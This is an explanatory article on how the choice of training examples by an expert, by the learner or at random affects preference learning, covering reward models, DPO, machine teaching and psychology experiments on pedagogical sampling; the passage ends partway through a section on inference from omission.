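# Expert-chosen and learner-chosen training examples in preference learning

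## Preference learning and the three ways examples get chosen

Preference learning means learning what someone wants from their comparisons, ratings, demonstrations or corrections. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. It is now a routine stage in building chat assistants. People, or models standing in for them, pick the better of two replies, and training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of reply that gets picked.

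In preference learning, the examples to be judged can be chosen by the user, by the learner, or at random. Suppose an assistant must learn how long a reply one particular user will accept. The user could choose the examples, such as a 140-word reply that was fine and a 170-word reply that was too long. The assistant could instead show the user two versions of an answer and ask which is better. Or a script could pull old replies from the log at random for the user to mark. The user makes every judgement in all three cases, and only the way the examples are chosen differs. Does the way they are chosen change what the assistant learns?

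An expert-chosen example is one picked by someone who knows the target and wants the learner to learn it. A user counts as the expert on their own patience, with no credentials needed. A learner-chosen example, also called model-selected or self-queried, is one the learner picks and sends out for labelling. Training this way is called active learning. Researchers compare both kinds with a random baseline, which uses examples drawn at random from the same pool of candidates.

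### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

Many systems store what they have learned in a reward model, a function that scores behaviour by how much people want it. The evidence for this model mostly comes from demonstrations and comparison queries. A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour that a person performs or writes, such as the reply a user had hoped for. In a comparison query, a person sees two or more options and picks the best. Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that people usually find it easier to compare two things than to give each an absolute score, and that they do it more reliably.

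*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are shown on the screen, but in a demonstration they include everything the person could have done, which nobody lists. A demonstration can therefore rule out far more possible goals than one comparison does, but the learner has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess makes its inference about the person's goal less accurate. For example, a user who writes a 90-word reply may have preferred 90 words to 200, or may have had only two minutes to type, in which case 200 words may not have been an option.

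The standard way to turn a choice into evidence is a formula for how likely a person is to choose option a over option b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(a) − R(b))))

R is the person's reward for each option, and β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably choices follow preferences. Suppose a 120-word reply is worth 2 to the user and a 300-word reply is worth 1. The user picks the shorter reply 73% of the time with β = 1, 95% with β = 3, and 50% with β = 0.

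The assistant can also use these numbers to infer a user's rewards from a choice. Suppose it starts at even odds between a user with those rewards and a user with the two rewards swapped, and the user then picks the short reply once. The assistant's confidence that the user likes short replies rises from 50% to 73% if it assumes β = 1, and to 95% if it assumes β = 3. A higher assumed β makes the same choice stronger evidence, which is why β matters so much once a learner has to weight an expert's examples against answers to its own queries.

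With β fixed at 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is the basis of most current work. The model predicts almost no mistakes when one option is much better, but people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate even when the answer is obvious. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. To allow for mistakes, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which limits the predicted chance of choosing the better clip to 95%, however large the difference in reward.

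*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. DPO defines a reply's reward as how much more probable the reply is under the model than under a frozen reference copy. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO has its own β, a different quantity that controls how closely training holds the model to the reference copy.

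### Who picks and who labels

Picking an example and labelling it are separate jobs, and different people can do them. Real projects fill all four combinations.

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), specialists both devised the prompts and judged the replies. They drew the prompts from their own knowledge of the field, questions that kept coming up in teaching and community work, and topics where current models often went wrong. They graded each reply as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and wrote better replies or reworked existing ones where needed. Expert-chosen examples can therefore take the learner's failures into account.

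*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a looser case of expert choice, in which the developers of an open language model set the share of each subject area but did not pick individual examples. Guided by intuition from earlier trials, they drew up nine candidate mixes of prompts and compared them with near-uniform random sampling, which had proved a strong baseline. A GPT model judged many of the pairs.

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical case where the learner chooses the examples and experts label them. An algorithm selects pairs of patient outcomes that trade symptoms against side effects and quality of life, and clinicians say which outcome they prefer. The algorithm targets the trade-offs that decide which treatment is better, so that clinicians don't spend time on the rest.

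Christiano and colleagues had the learner choose the examples and non-experts label them. They trained three reward models, drew ten candidate pairs of clips for each pair they would show, and kept the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task then chose the better clip in each pair.

| | Expert labels | Non-expert labels |
|---|---|---|
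| **Expert picks** | *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*: specialists devise prompts, grade replies and write better ones | *Olmo 3*: developers hand-craft the prompt mix, a GPT model judges pairs |
| **Learner picks** | *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*: an algorithm selects pairs of outcomes, clinicians choose | Christiano and colleagues: disagreement between reward models selects clips, contractors choose |

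The choice of labeller matters a good deal even when the examples stay the same. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of replies. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time (counting ties) and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha regards the 9.2% as a lower bound because these pairs are easier to judge. Expert labels are not necessarily correct either, since the two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs in the whole dataset.

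A user's choice of example can carry information that a label alone does not. A user who looks for a good example draws it from the set of acceptable replies, which is called strong sampling. In weak sampling, an example is drawn at random, whether or not it is acceptable, and labelled afterwards.

### What "generalise" means here

Generalisation can mean two things. One is how the learner behaves on cases unlike the training set, for example when an assistant learned about length from coding questions and the user now asks about a tenancy agreement. The other is the breadth of the rule the learner inferred. If every reply the user rejected was over 150 words and also full of bullet points, the examples fit "keep it under 150 words" and "no bullet points" equally well. Fresh replies from the same log may never separate the two rules, but a long reply in plain prose would.

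In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), participants steered a robot arm towards a goal while keeping it clear of an obstacle, and the system inferred a reward function from five such demonstrations. In several cases the inferred function put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. When the researchers switched to a layout with the obstacle closer to the arm, the arm did not move towards the goal.

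Reward models for text can go wrong in a similar way. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs expressing opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can handle a range of preferences. Each of its 1,097 items has four replies in distinct styles, and each reply comes with three differently worded prompts that ask for its style. A reward model that always scores the same reply highest within an item can be right on only a quarter of the prompts.

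### What spoils a naive comparison

Expert-chosen and learner-chosen examples usually differ in more than who chose them, so much of the apparent evidence about selection reflects those other differences.

The most common problem in comparing expert-chosen and learner-chosen examples is that experts tend to give demonstrations while learners tend to ask comparison queries. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people train the robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 queries that the system chose. Participants preferred the second method and judged that it produced the better robot. This isn't clear evidence for learner-chosen examples, because the form of the data changed along with the chooser, and many participants struggled with the keyboard controls and gave poor demonstrations. The amounts of data are also not obviously comparable, since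 a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, although the researchers picked the numbers so that a simulated learner would do about equally well either way. A cleaner test would use only comparisons and vary only whether the person or the system picks the pair.

Label quality is another confound. Going by Jha's figures, if specialists label the expert-chosen set and crowdworkers label the learner's queries, about a quarter of the labels could differ regardless of how the examples were selected. Selection can also make the labels less reliable. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that is learning how fast to merge and asks whether the passenger would prefer 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range in half, but no human can answer it. Experts can also give poor examples. In simulated trials on the robot-arm task, learning was slower when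 it started from three demonstrations than from one, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well.

The amount of data also matters. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested several rules for choosing which two replies a judge model should compare. Language models fine-tuned with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two best rules beat models fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. With two alternatives to DPO, random pairs also did very well, but only in large quantities. So a comparison at 5,000 pairs and one at 60,000 could support different conclusions about whether choosing pairs is worth the effort. Giving both sides the same number of pairs helps but does not fully solve the problem. The Olmo 3 developers found that more pairs did not always improve DPO, and they treated dataset size as a setting to tune, so any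 single size may happen to suit one side.

The pool may matter as much as the method of choosing from it. Melikidze and colleagues drew candidate replies from 30 models in 12 families, so their pool held a wide range of good and bad answers. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues drew theirs from the model being trained (on-policy data). With equal labelling budgets, choosing by uncertainty barely improved win rates over choosing at random. Oh and colleagues suspect that a model's own replies are already informative enough that a random sample suffices. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different selection rules, so they don't prove that the pool made the difference. Comparisons with experts are harder still, because an expert who writes an example from scratch isn't drawing from the learner's pool. A random sample from that pool is then the wrong baseline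 for the expert's examples.

Even with form, labels, amount and pool all held equal, the chosen examples may share some simpler property that explains their advantage. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ran a small pilot in which they trained a model on pairs on which a panel of reward models disagreed. Averaged over three training runs, it scored 0.023 higher than a model trained on random pairs, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so there may be no effect. They noted that a proper study would also need comparison sets matched for length, initial reward score, and the size of the update each example causes, but they ran only the random comparison. The length control is the one that would matter for the assistant and its user. If the pairs the assistant asks about happen to contain unusually long replies, it might learn the user's limit faster than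 it would from random pairs, but any other set with the same share of long replies might have taught it just as well.

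## How few examples a teacher or a questioning learner needs

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training examples when the person choosing already knows what the learner should learn. In the field's standard example, the learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner is an assistant and the threshold is the longest reply a user will accept, on a scale where 1 stands for 1,000 words. This user's limit is 150 words, or 0.15. The user correctly marks every example as fine or too long, whoever chose it. The assistant has to find the limit to within an error ε, where ε = 0.001 is one word.

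### Finding one threshold

Suppose a script draws n old replies at random, with lengths spread evenly over the scale. The limit lies between the longest reply marked fine and the shortest marked too long, so only those two matter. The n lengths cut the scale into n + 1 gaps. The limit is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, so the gap containing it averages about 2/n of the scale, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Narrowing it to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, or about 1,000 for one word.

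The assistant needs far fewer examples if it picks the lengths itself. It asks about 500 words, learns that this is too long, and rules out anything above it. It then asks about 250 (too long), 125 (fine), 188 (too long) and 156 (too long). After these five answers, the limit must lie between 125 and 156. Each answer halves the gap, so n questions leave a gap of 1/2ⁿ of the original range, and narrowing the gap to a fraction ε takes log₂(1/ε) questions. Ten questions leave 1/1,024 of the range, or just under one word.

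A user who knows the limit needs only two examples, one ε/2 below it and one ε/2 above. In whole words, these are a 150-word reply marked fine and a 151-word reply marked too long. For more precision, the user moves the two lengths closer together and needs no extra examples. Zhu (2013) writes in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* that an active learner still has to explore the boundary, while a teacher can guide the learner to it.

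| Error allowed | Random examples (order of magnitude) | Learner's questions | Teacher's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (100 words) | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 (10 words) | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 (1 word) | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) argues that people often know a target well enough to pick good examples of it but can't write it down in a form the learner can use. A geologist, for example, can sort rocks reliably but still has to teach students by showing them samples. Reply length is an artificially easy case, because a user who knows the limit could just type "150 words". Tone would be a more realistic case.

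### Teaching dimension

The number of examples the teacher needs, two in this case, is called the target's teaching dimension. It is defined for a version-space learner, which keeps every hypothesis that fits all its examples so far. A set of examples is a teaching set if it leaves this learner with only the target, and the teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set.

Liu and Zhu (2015) give an example in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* that uses the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and eleven possible thresholds. To teach the threshold 9, the teacher shows that 8 falls below it and 9 does not, so the teaching dimension is 2. The thresholds at the two ends need only one example each. A learner asking its own questions would need up to four, because each answer at best halves the remaining possibilities. With 1,000 possible thresholds, it would need up to ten, while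 the teaching dimension would still be 2.

The difference arises because the learner's questions have to work whichever hypothesis is true, while the teacher knows the true one and only has to separate it from the rest. Each label carries at most one bit, but the teacher's choice of examples also carries information, as when the user chose 150 and 151 because of where the limit is. Teaching never takes more examples than good questioning, because the teacher could always present the learner's own questions with their answers.

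The gap can be much wider than for thresholds. Suppose there are 1,000 reply templates and the user accepts exactly one. The user can teach this preference with a single example by showing the assistant that template. An assistant that asks about one template at a time might need 999 questions, because each "no" rules out only one template.

The teaching dimension also depends on the learner. If the threshold can be any real number, no finite set of examples narrows a version-space learner to a single value, so the teaching dimension is infinite. A learner that always picks the midpoint between the closest examples on either side of the threshold can learn the exact value from two examples.

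### What the teacher has to know

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) describes the usual assumptions about the teacher's knowledge as unrealistic. The two-example result holds only if the teacher knows both the target and how the learner works, and the learner can represent the target.

Few users know their length limit to the exact word. Suppose this user is sure only that 120 words is fine and 180 is too long. The assistant could find the limit within that 60-word gap by asking six questions, instead of the ten it would need from scratch, provided the user can answer them. A user who can't answer the last few can't pick the ideal pair of examples either. Zhu represents an uncertain teacher's knowledge as a probability distribution over thresholds. He also considers a learner that struggles to tell similar examples apart. If learning effort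 is inversely proportional to the distance between two examples, the best pair sits a fixed distance apart, and the teacher accepts the resulting error.

Suppose the limit is 0.5, and the user shows a reply at 0.2 that was fine and one at 0.8 that was too long. A learner that takes the midpoint gets 0.5. A cautious learner that takes the lowest value consistent with the examples gets 0.2, which is wrong by 0.3. A pair at 0.4995 and 0.5005 would have brought either learner within 0.001 of the limit, so a teacher who can construct any example should use the narrow pair.

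A teacher limited to existing examples may not have a pair that closely brackets the threshold. In *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018), the teacher searches a random training set for the pair of acceptable and unacceptable examples whose midpoint is closest to the threshold. A learner that sets its threshold midway between the nearest examples on either side can then do better with that pair than with the whole set. Fifty acceptable and fifty unacceptable replies make 2,500 pairs, so one is likely to be centred almost exactly on the threshold. The gain disappears if the learner doesn't use the midpoint.

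Zhu and colleagues give a similar case for ridge regression, which fits a line while pulling its slope towards zero with a strength λ. From a single example (x, y), their learner infers a slope of xy/(x² + λ). A teacher who wants to teach a slope of 1 and believes λ is 1 shows x = 1, y = 2, which gives 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The teacher deliberately gives a false y to cancel the pull towards zero. If λ is really 2, the learner infers a slope of 2/3.

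The last premise fails when the user's real rule is more complicated than anything the learner can represent. Suppose the user accepts up to 150 words for ordinary questions and 400 for coding questions, but the assistant can learn only one limit. If 80% of requests are ordinary and reply lengths are spread evenly up to 1,000 words, the assistant would misjudge 5% of replies with a limit of 150 and 20% with a limit of 400. Zhu suggests treating the closest hypothesis the learner can represent as the target, which here is 150. But a user who doesn't know that the assistant can learn only one limit might well give the coding examples, 400 words as acceptable and 401 as too long, and so cause four times as many errors as necessary.

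The assistant could not detect the problem from that pair, because a single limit fits both examples. A random sample of 1,000 replies would include about 250 between 150 and 400 words long, with roughly 200 marked too long and 50 marked fine. No single limit fits those labels. Locating a threshold with random examples takes many of them, but they can show that a threshold is the wrong kind of rule.

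### Teaching a learner whose workings are unknown

Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, prove that a teacher who doesn't know the learner's hypothesis class and can't interact with the learner can do no better than give random examples. The narrow pair is consistent with this result because it works only on learners that fit their examples and are looking for a threshold on length. An assistant looking for a rule about bullet points might learn nothing from a 150-word reply and a 151-word reply. *Teaching a black-box learner* also proves that a teacher who can interact with the learner can efficiently find a teaching set close to the best possible one.

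Wang, Wu and Goodman (2022), in *Know Thy Student*, tested a simple interaction in which the teacher diagnoses the learner before teaching. For ridge regression, the teacher guessed a value of λ, asked the learner for a prediction, and compared it with what a learner with that λ would predict. Five such probes were enough to bring the learner's error close to zero, whereas teachers who guessed λ and taught without probing could do arbitrarily badly. Probing made no difference for support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes. These learners separated the classes whether the teacher probed, guessed or left them to learn from an ordinary training set. A teacher may therefore not need to know the learner's algorithm if every plausible algorithm would draw much the same conclusion from the data.

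In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018), the teacher can't see the learner's parameters and represents examples with different features from the learner's. The teacher gives the learner "exams" to estimate its current state. If the learner answers with numerical predictions, the teacher can reconstruct a linear learner exactly, using as many questions as the teacher has features. If the learner returns only class labels, the teacher can only approximate it. Under suitable conditions, learners taught this way improved faster than learners given random examples. However, the teacher did know the learner's loss function and training algorithm.

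A teacher who knows the learner's algorithm may gain nothing by checking on the learner between examples. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) finds that checking does not speed up teaching for the standard kinds of version-space learner. It does help when a learner moves from its current hypothesis to a similar one, because the best next example then depends on which hypothesis the learner currently holds.

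### Teaching a learner that also asks questions

A user could also answer the assistant's questions and volunteer examples along the way. Wang, Singla and Chen (2021), in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, study a version of this in which the learner asks about one example per round, and the teacher labels it and adds a second. If the teacher plans perfectly and can add any example, the total number of examples, including those the learner asks about, is at most twice the teaching dimension. This is because the teacher can deliver the smallest teaching set one example at a time, and at worst the learner wastes an equal number of questions.

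Wang and colleagues quote an upper limit on the number of questions a learner needs without a teacher, which is the teaching dimension times the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. This limit fails for the 1,000 templates, where the learner needs more than the ten or so questions it allows. The limit holds if the teaching dimension is replaced with the extended teaching dimension, a stricter measure that also counts the examples needed to deal with labels that fit no hypothesis.

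Perfect planning is computationally hard, so they also examine a greedy teacher, who at each step adds the example that rules out the most hypotheses. They construct a case where a learner needs three examples on its own and four with the greedy teacher's help. After the teacher's first example, one particular question would identify the correct hypothesis. But the learner prefers questions that split the remaining hypotheses evenly, and this one no longer does, so the learner asks something else. The four examples fit into two rounds, while the learner alone takes three, so the help is harmful only if using fewer examples matters more than using fewer rounds.

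The loss can be much larger when the teacher may add only examples similar to the learner's question. In another constructed case with 10,404 hypotheses, the greedy teacher and the learner use 105 examples, where better planning would need only four.

In simulations on two sets of insect pictures, a greedy teacher who could add any picture always reduced the average effort of learning. Teachers limited to a small selection, chosen for its similarity or dissimilarity to the learner's question, usually made the learner do worse than it did alone, because the added pictures mostly repeated what the learner had already found out from its question. Similarly, a user who has told an assistant that 250 words is too long adds little by saying that 260 is too long.

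### Comparisons and demonstrations with a linear reward

Most preference learning involves more than one threshold. A common model gives each reply a list of features φ, such as brevity and level of detail, and scores it as a weighted sum, R = w·φ. If the user prefers reply A to reply B, then w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0. This inequality divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary through the origin, and the learner discards the weights on the wrong side. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which reply scores higher, so only the direction of w matters.

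With two features, the direction is an angle. Suppose earlier answers have placed it between 0° and 90°, and the truth is 20°. An assistant choosing its own comparison would split the range at 45°, leaving half of it. A user who knew the answer could offer a comparison that splits the range at 22.5°, leaving a quarter. The user's comparison provides two bits of information instead of one.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, show why a learner can't match this by asking bolder questions. If one answer would keep a share m of the possibilities and the other would keep 1 − m, the expected gain is

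−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

bits, which is never more than one. A question that might cut the possibilities to 10% gains 3.3 bits if it succeeds, but it succeeds only 10% of the time, and the average gain is 0.47 bits. A teacher knows in advance which comparisons will succeed.

In their simulations, which used 10 to 30 features, the learner needed about 1.6 comparisons per feature when it chose them and 0.8 when an ideal teacher did. With 30 features, that is 48 comparisons against 24. This twofold advantage is small compared with the one in the threshold example, but the simulations only counted the comparisons needed to reach an average alignment of 0.8, or about 37° from the true direction. Even an ideal teacher needs at least as many cuts as there are features to enclose a direction tightly. Once there are enough cuts, a teacher can get more precision just by placing them closer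 together, while a learner has to ask more questions. The teacher's advantage should therefore grow as the required precision rises.

The ideal teacher always knew exactly what the learner had learned. When four teachers took turns without seeing one another's examples, they taught some things the learner already knew, and the number of comparisons needed rose to 1.1 per feature. It fell to about 0.95 when the learner began each teacher's turn with a comparison chosen to correct that teacher's estimate of what the learner knew. Mirenzi and Admoni also ran a study with 101 people, but they did not analyse the rounds in which the learner chose the comparisons, so the evidence for the factor of two comes from simulated teachers.

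Other assumptions about the learner give much smaller numbers. Liu and Zhu's results imply that a support vector machine can learn the direction of w from one comparison, if the two replies differ in exact proportion to the true weights. The same comparison leaves a version-space learner with half of all directions still possible. *Preference-based Teaching* (2017) shows that two examples are enough for any number of features if teacher and learner agree beforehand on an order in which to consider the hypotheses. (The "preference" in the title is this order and has nothing to do with what a person wants.)

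A single demonstration supplies many constraints on the reward function. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) studies learners that infer a reward function from demonstrations. At every step, the action taken must be at least as good as each alternative, and each of these comparisons restricts the possible reward functions to a half-space. The paper's algorithm finds every constraint implied by the teacher's complete behaviour and removes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most constraints still missing.

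On 20 random grid worlds with eight features, the algorithm chose an average of 17 single-step demonstrations, after which the learner picked a wrong action in 0.7% of positions. An older method, which picks demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of possible weights, stopped after about eight, and the learner was wrong in 19% of positions. The older method can stop too early because a set of weights can have no volume and still contain many different weights. This happens when the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same position, which confines the possible weights to a flat slice.

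Brown and Niekum then used their algorithm as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 grid worlds, a learner that asked about the positions where it risked the worst mistakes did nearly as well as one taught by the algorithm. A learner that asked where it was least sure of the right action ended up no better than one asking at random. But each answer in this experiment was a whole demonstration, so the limit of one bit per answer did not apply. Learners that can ask for demonstrations may have less to gain from a teacher than learners that can only ask for comparisons.

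## What a learner can infer from the fact that a teacher chose the example

A version-space learner only checks which hypotheses fit its examples, so it infers the same thing from an approved reply whether the user, the assistant or a script picked it. A learner can often infer more by considering how the examples were chosen. If someone who knows the rule picked three examples to illustrate it, and all three share a feature, that feature is probably part of the rule, but if the learner picked them, the shared feature may only reflect the learner's own habits.

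### The size principle

Suppose a learner is working out what the new word "wug" covers. Of 15 objects with the same shape, five are red. At first, the learner thinks the word is equally likely to cover all 15 or only the five red ones. A teacher who knows the meaning then points out three wugs, all of them red.

Suppose the teacher draws each example at random from the wugs, with every wug equally likely and repeats allowed. If only the red objects are wugs, the chance of drawing these three in this order is (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. If all 15 objects are wugs, it is (1/15)³, or 1 in 3,375. The examples therefore favour the narrow meaning by 27 to 1, and the learner's confidence in it should rise from 50% to 96%.

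Now suppose the teacher points out only one red wug. The learner then picks two more red objects, asks about each, and hears "yes" both times. The teacher's example still favours the narrow meaning by 3 to 1, but the learner's own picks add nothing, because the answer would have been "yes" under either meaning. The learner's confidence in the narrow meaning therefore stays at 75%. The learner has seen three red wugs in both cases, but it should give a blue object of the same shape a 25% chance of being a wug here, compared with 4% when the teacher chose all three examples.

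*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) gives the formulas for strong and weak sampling. Under strong sampling, the probability of drawing a particular example that fits a hypothesis h is 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of objects h covers. Under weak sampling, it is 1/n, where n is the number of objects in the whole set, whatever h is. The learner can therefore learn only from the label of a weakly sampled example. Strongly sampled examples also favour smaller hypotheses, and the advantage multiplies with each example, which psychologists call the size principle. If one hypothesis covers three times as many objects as another, and both fit the data, one example favours the smaller by 3 to 1, two by 9 to 1 and three by 27 to 1.

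If the teacher never repeats an object, three red examples favour the narrow meaning by 45.5 to 1 instead of 27 to 1. The learner's starting odds also matter, since people tend to assume that a new word names a mid-level category, such as "dog" rather than "dalmatian". A learner who starts at 9 to 1 for the broad meaning would end at 3 to 1 for the narrow meaning if the teacher picked all three examples, but at 3 to 1 for the broad meaning if the teacher picked only one. Who picked the examples can therefore change the learner's best guess as well as its confidence.

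The learner in this example also asked poor questions. It could have found the answer with one question by picking a blue object, since "yes" would have meant all 15 objects and "no" only the red ones.

### Whether people draw the inference

In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people generalize a new word differently when a teacher picks all the examples than when they pick some themselves. Everyone saw three examples of the word, all from one subcategory. A knowledgeable teacher supplied all three to one group. The other group got one from the teacher and found the other two themselves. Participants in the teacher group more often limited the word to the subcategory. The difference was 1.49 standard deviations (Cohen's d) among 14 adults and 1.21 among 24 children. Both are large, since psychologists usually regard 0.5 as medium. But with so few people, the 95% interval for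 the adults ran from 0.01 to 2.97, so the true effect could have been close to zero or much larger than the estimate.

Lewis and Frank (2016) ran the experiment five more times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. Participants saw 30 objects in two categories of 15, each with three subcategories of five. One object was already circled. People in the teacher group pressed a button that circled two more from the same subcategory, while people in the learner group clicked on two objects of their choice. Everyone then said which of several other objects the word applied to.

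| Study | Setting | People analysed | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | In person | 14 | 1.49 | 0.01 to 2.97 |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children | In person | 24 | 1.21 | 0.19 to 2.23 |
| Replication 1 | Online | 195 | 0.17 | −0.17 to 0.51 |
| Replication 2 | Online, with a picture of the teacher | 90 | 0.33 | −0.22 to 0.88 |
| Replication 3 | In person | 31 | 0.45 | −0.38 to 1.28 |
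| Replication 4 | Online, with more uniform subcategories | 140 | 0.59 | 0.15 to 1.03 |
| Replication 5 | Preregistered repeat of replication 4 | 347 | 0.71 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| All seven pooled | | | 0.53 | 0.28 to 0.78 |

All five replications found an effect in the same direction, but only the last two were statistically significant. The pooled effect is about a third of the original estimate for adults. The more uniform objects in the last two replications may have strengthened the effect, since the size principle predicts a weaker one when subcategories are hard to tell apart. But Lewis and Frank caution against reading much into such differences. Replications 4 and 5 used the same procedure, and their effects still differed by 0.12.

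The pooled effect is also smaller than the wug calculation implies. In that calculation, the odds on the broad meaning were 1 to 27 when the teacher picked all three examples and 1 to 3 when the learner picked two of them. If people give the broad answer with the same probability they assign to the broad meaning, the odds of a broad answer should be nine times as high in the learner group, whatever meaning they favoured at the start. The pooled d of 0.53 corresponds to odds only about two and a half times as high. People seem to take account of who picked the examples, but much less than they should according to the calculation.

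The experiments don't show that people learn less from their own questions in general, because the researchers excluded the learners who asked the more useful question. To keep the examples the same in both groups, they left out anyone in the learner group who clicked on an object outside the subcategory, like the learner who picks a blue object. In the largest replication, this removed 63 of the 500 people recruited. The experiments therefore compare a teacher's examples only with those of learners whose questions could not have revealed which of the two meanings was right.

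### Teachers who choose for effect

The 27-to-1 figure assumes a teacher who picks wugs at random. A teacher who wanted to convey that all 15 objects were wugs would be unlikely to show three red ones, because that would mislead the learner. Shafto and colleagues describe this more purposeful choice with two linked rules, which make up the pedagogical sampling model:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

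P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is a set of examples, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Under the first rule, the teacher favours examples that would leave the learner with a strong belief in the right hypothesis. The number α controls how strong this preference is. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit, and as α grows the teacher concentrates on the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so the teacher is twice as likely to choose a set of examples that would leave the learner twice as confident in that hypothesis. Under the second rule, the learner updates by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the teacher chooses this way.

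The teacher's rule for choosing examples and the learner's rule for interpreting them depend on each other. One way to solve for both is to start with a learner who assumes the examples were chosen at random, work out what a teacher would show that learner, work out what a learner who knew this would conclude, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

In the wug example, the learner who reaches odds of 27 to 1 for the narrow meaning after three red examples gives the broad meaning a probability of only 1/28. Any set with a non-red object would make this learner certain of the broad meaning. A teacher who means all 15 objects, and who weights each set by the learner's resulting belief in that meaning, therefore gives each all-red set a weight of 1/28 and every other set a weight of 1. Random choice from the 15 objects produces three red ones once in 27 times, but this teacher would choose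 them only once in 729. A learner who knows that the teacher chooses this way can therefore favour the narrow meaning by 729 to 1 after three red examples. Further rounds of the calculation raise the odds more.

Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment can't show whether people assume the teacher chose examples at random from inside the category or chose them to be helpful, since both assumptions predict narrower answers in the teacher group. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (2019) notes that many studies contrast strong with weak sampling, and many others contrast helpful with random sampling.

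Shafto and colleagues tested the teacher's half of the model with the rectangle game. A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points to help someone else guess where it is. Each point shows up as inside or outside the rectangle. After allowing for area, 87% of the inside points fell in the corners, whereas points picked at random would be spread evenly. Of the outside points, 97% fell in the zone nearest the edge. These teachers used much the same strategy as the user who shows a 150-word reply and a 151-word reply.

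Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle drew the rectangle with those points near its corners, while learners who had picked their own points did not. With one point inside and one outside, only people who had just played the teacher placed the inside point near a corner, so the inference may come more easily to someone who has had to choose examples for another person.

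The people who picked their own points also saw different points from everyone else, which makes the rectangle game an imperfect test. Another experiment by Shafto and colleagues avoids this problem. They showed 84 people three "widgets" (cards with a line on them) and asked which other line lengths could belong to a widget. Some people saw widgets that an earlier participant had chosen for teaching, and others saw random ones. Independently of this, the researchers told half the people that a teacher had chosen the widgets and half that the choice was random.

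People accepted a narrower range of lengths when they believed that a teacher had chosen the widgets. Since the experimenters varied only the description, the result can't be due to the examples or to the act of clicking on them. The actual source of the examples also affected the answers, because about half of the earlier participants had picked one short, one medium and one long line, so the teaching sets covered more of the range than random sets did. The broadest answers came from people who saw a teacher's examples and believed them to be random, and the narrowest from people who saw random examples and believed that a teacher had chosen them. A learner who is wrong about the source will therefore tend to accept too broad a range in the first case and too narrow a range in the second.

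### When leaving something out becomes evidence

A learner can also infer something from what a helpful teacher does not show. Suppose a child knows that a toy squeaks and thinks there is a 50% chance that it also has a light. An adult demonstrates the squeak and stops. If the adult had found the squeak by chance, the child should still think the chance of a light is 50%.

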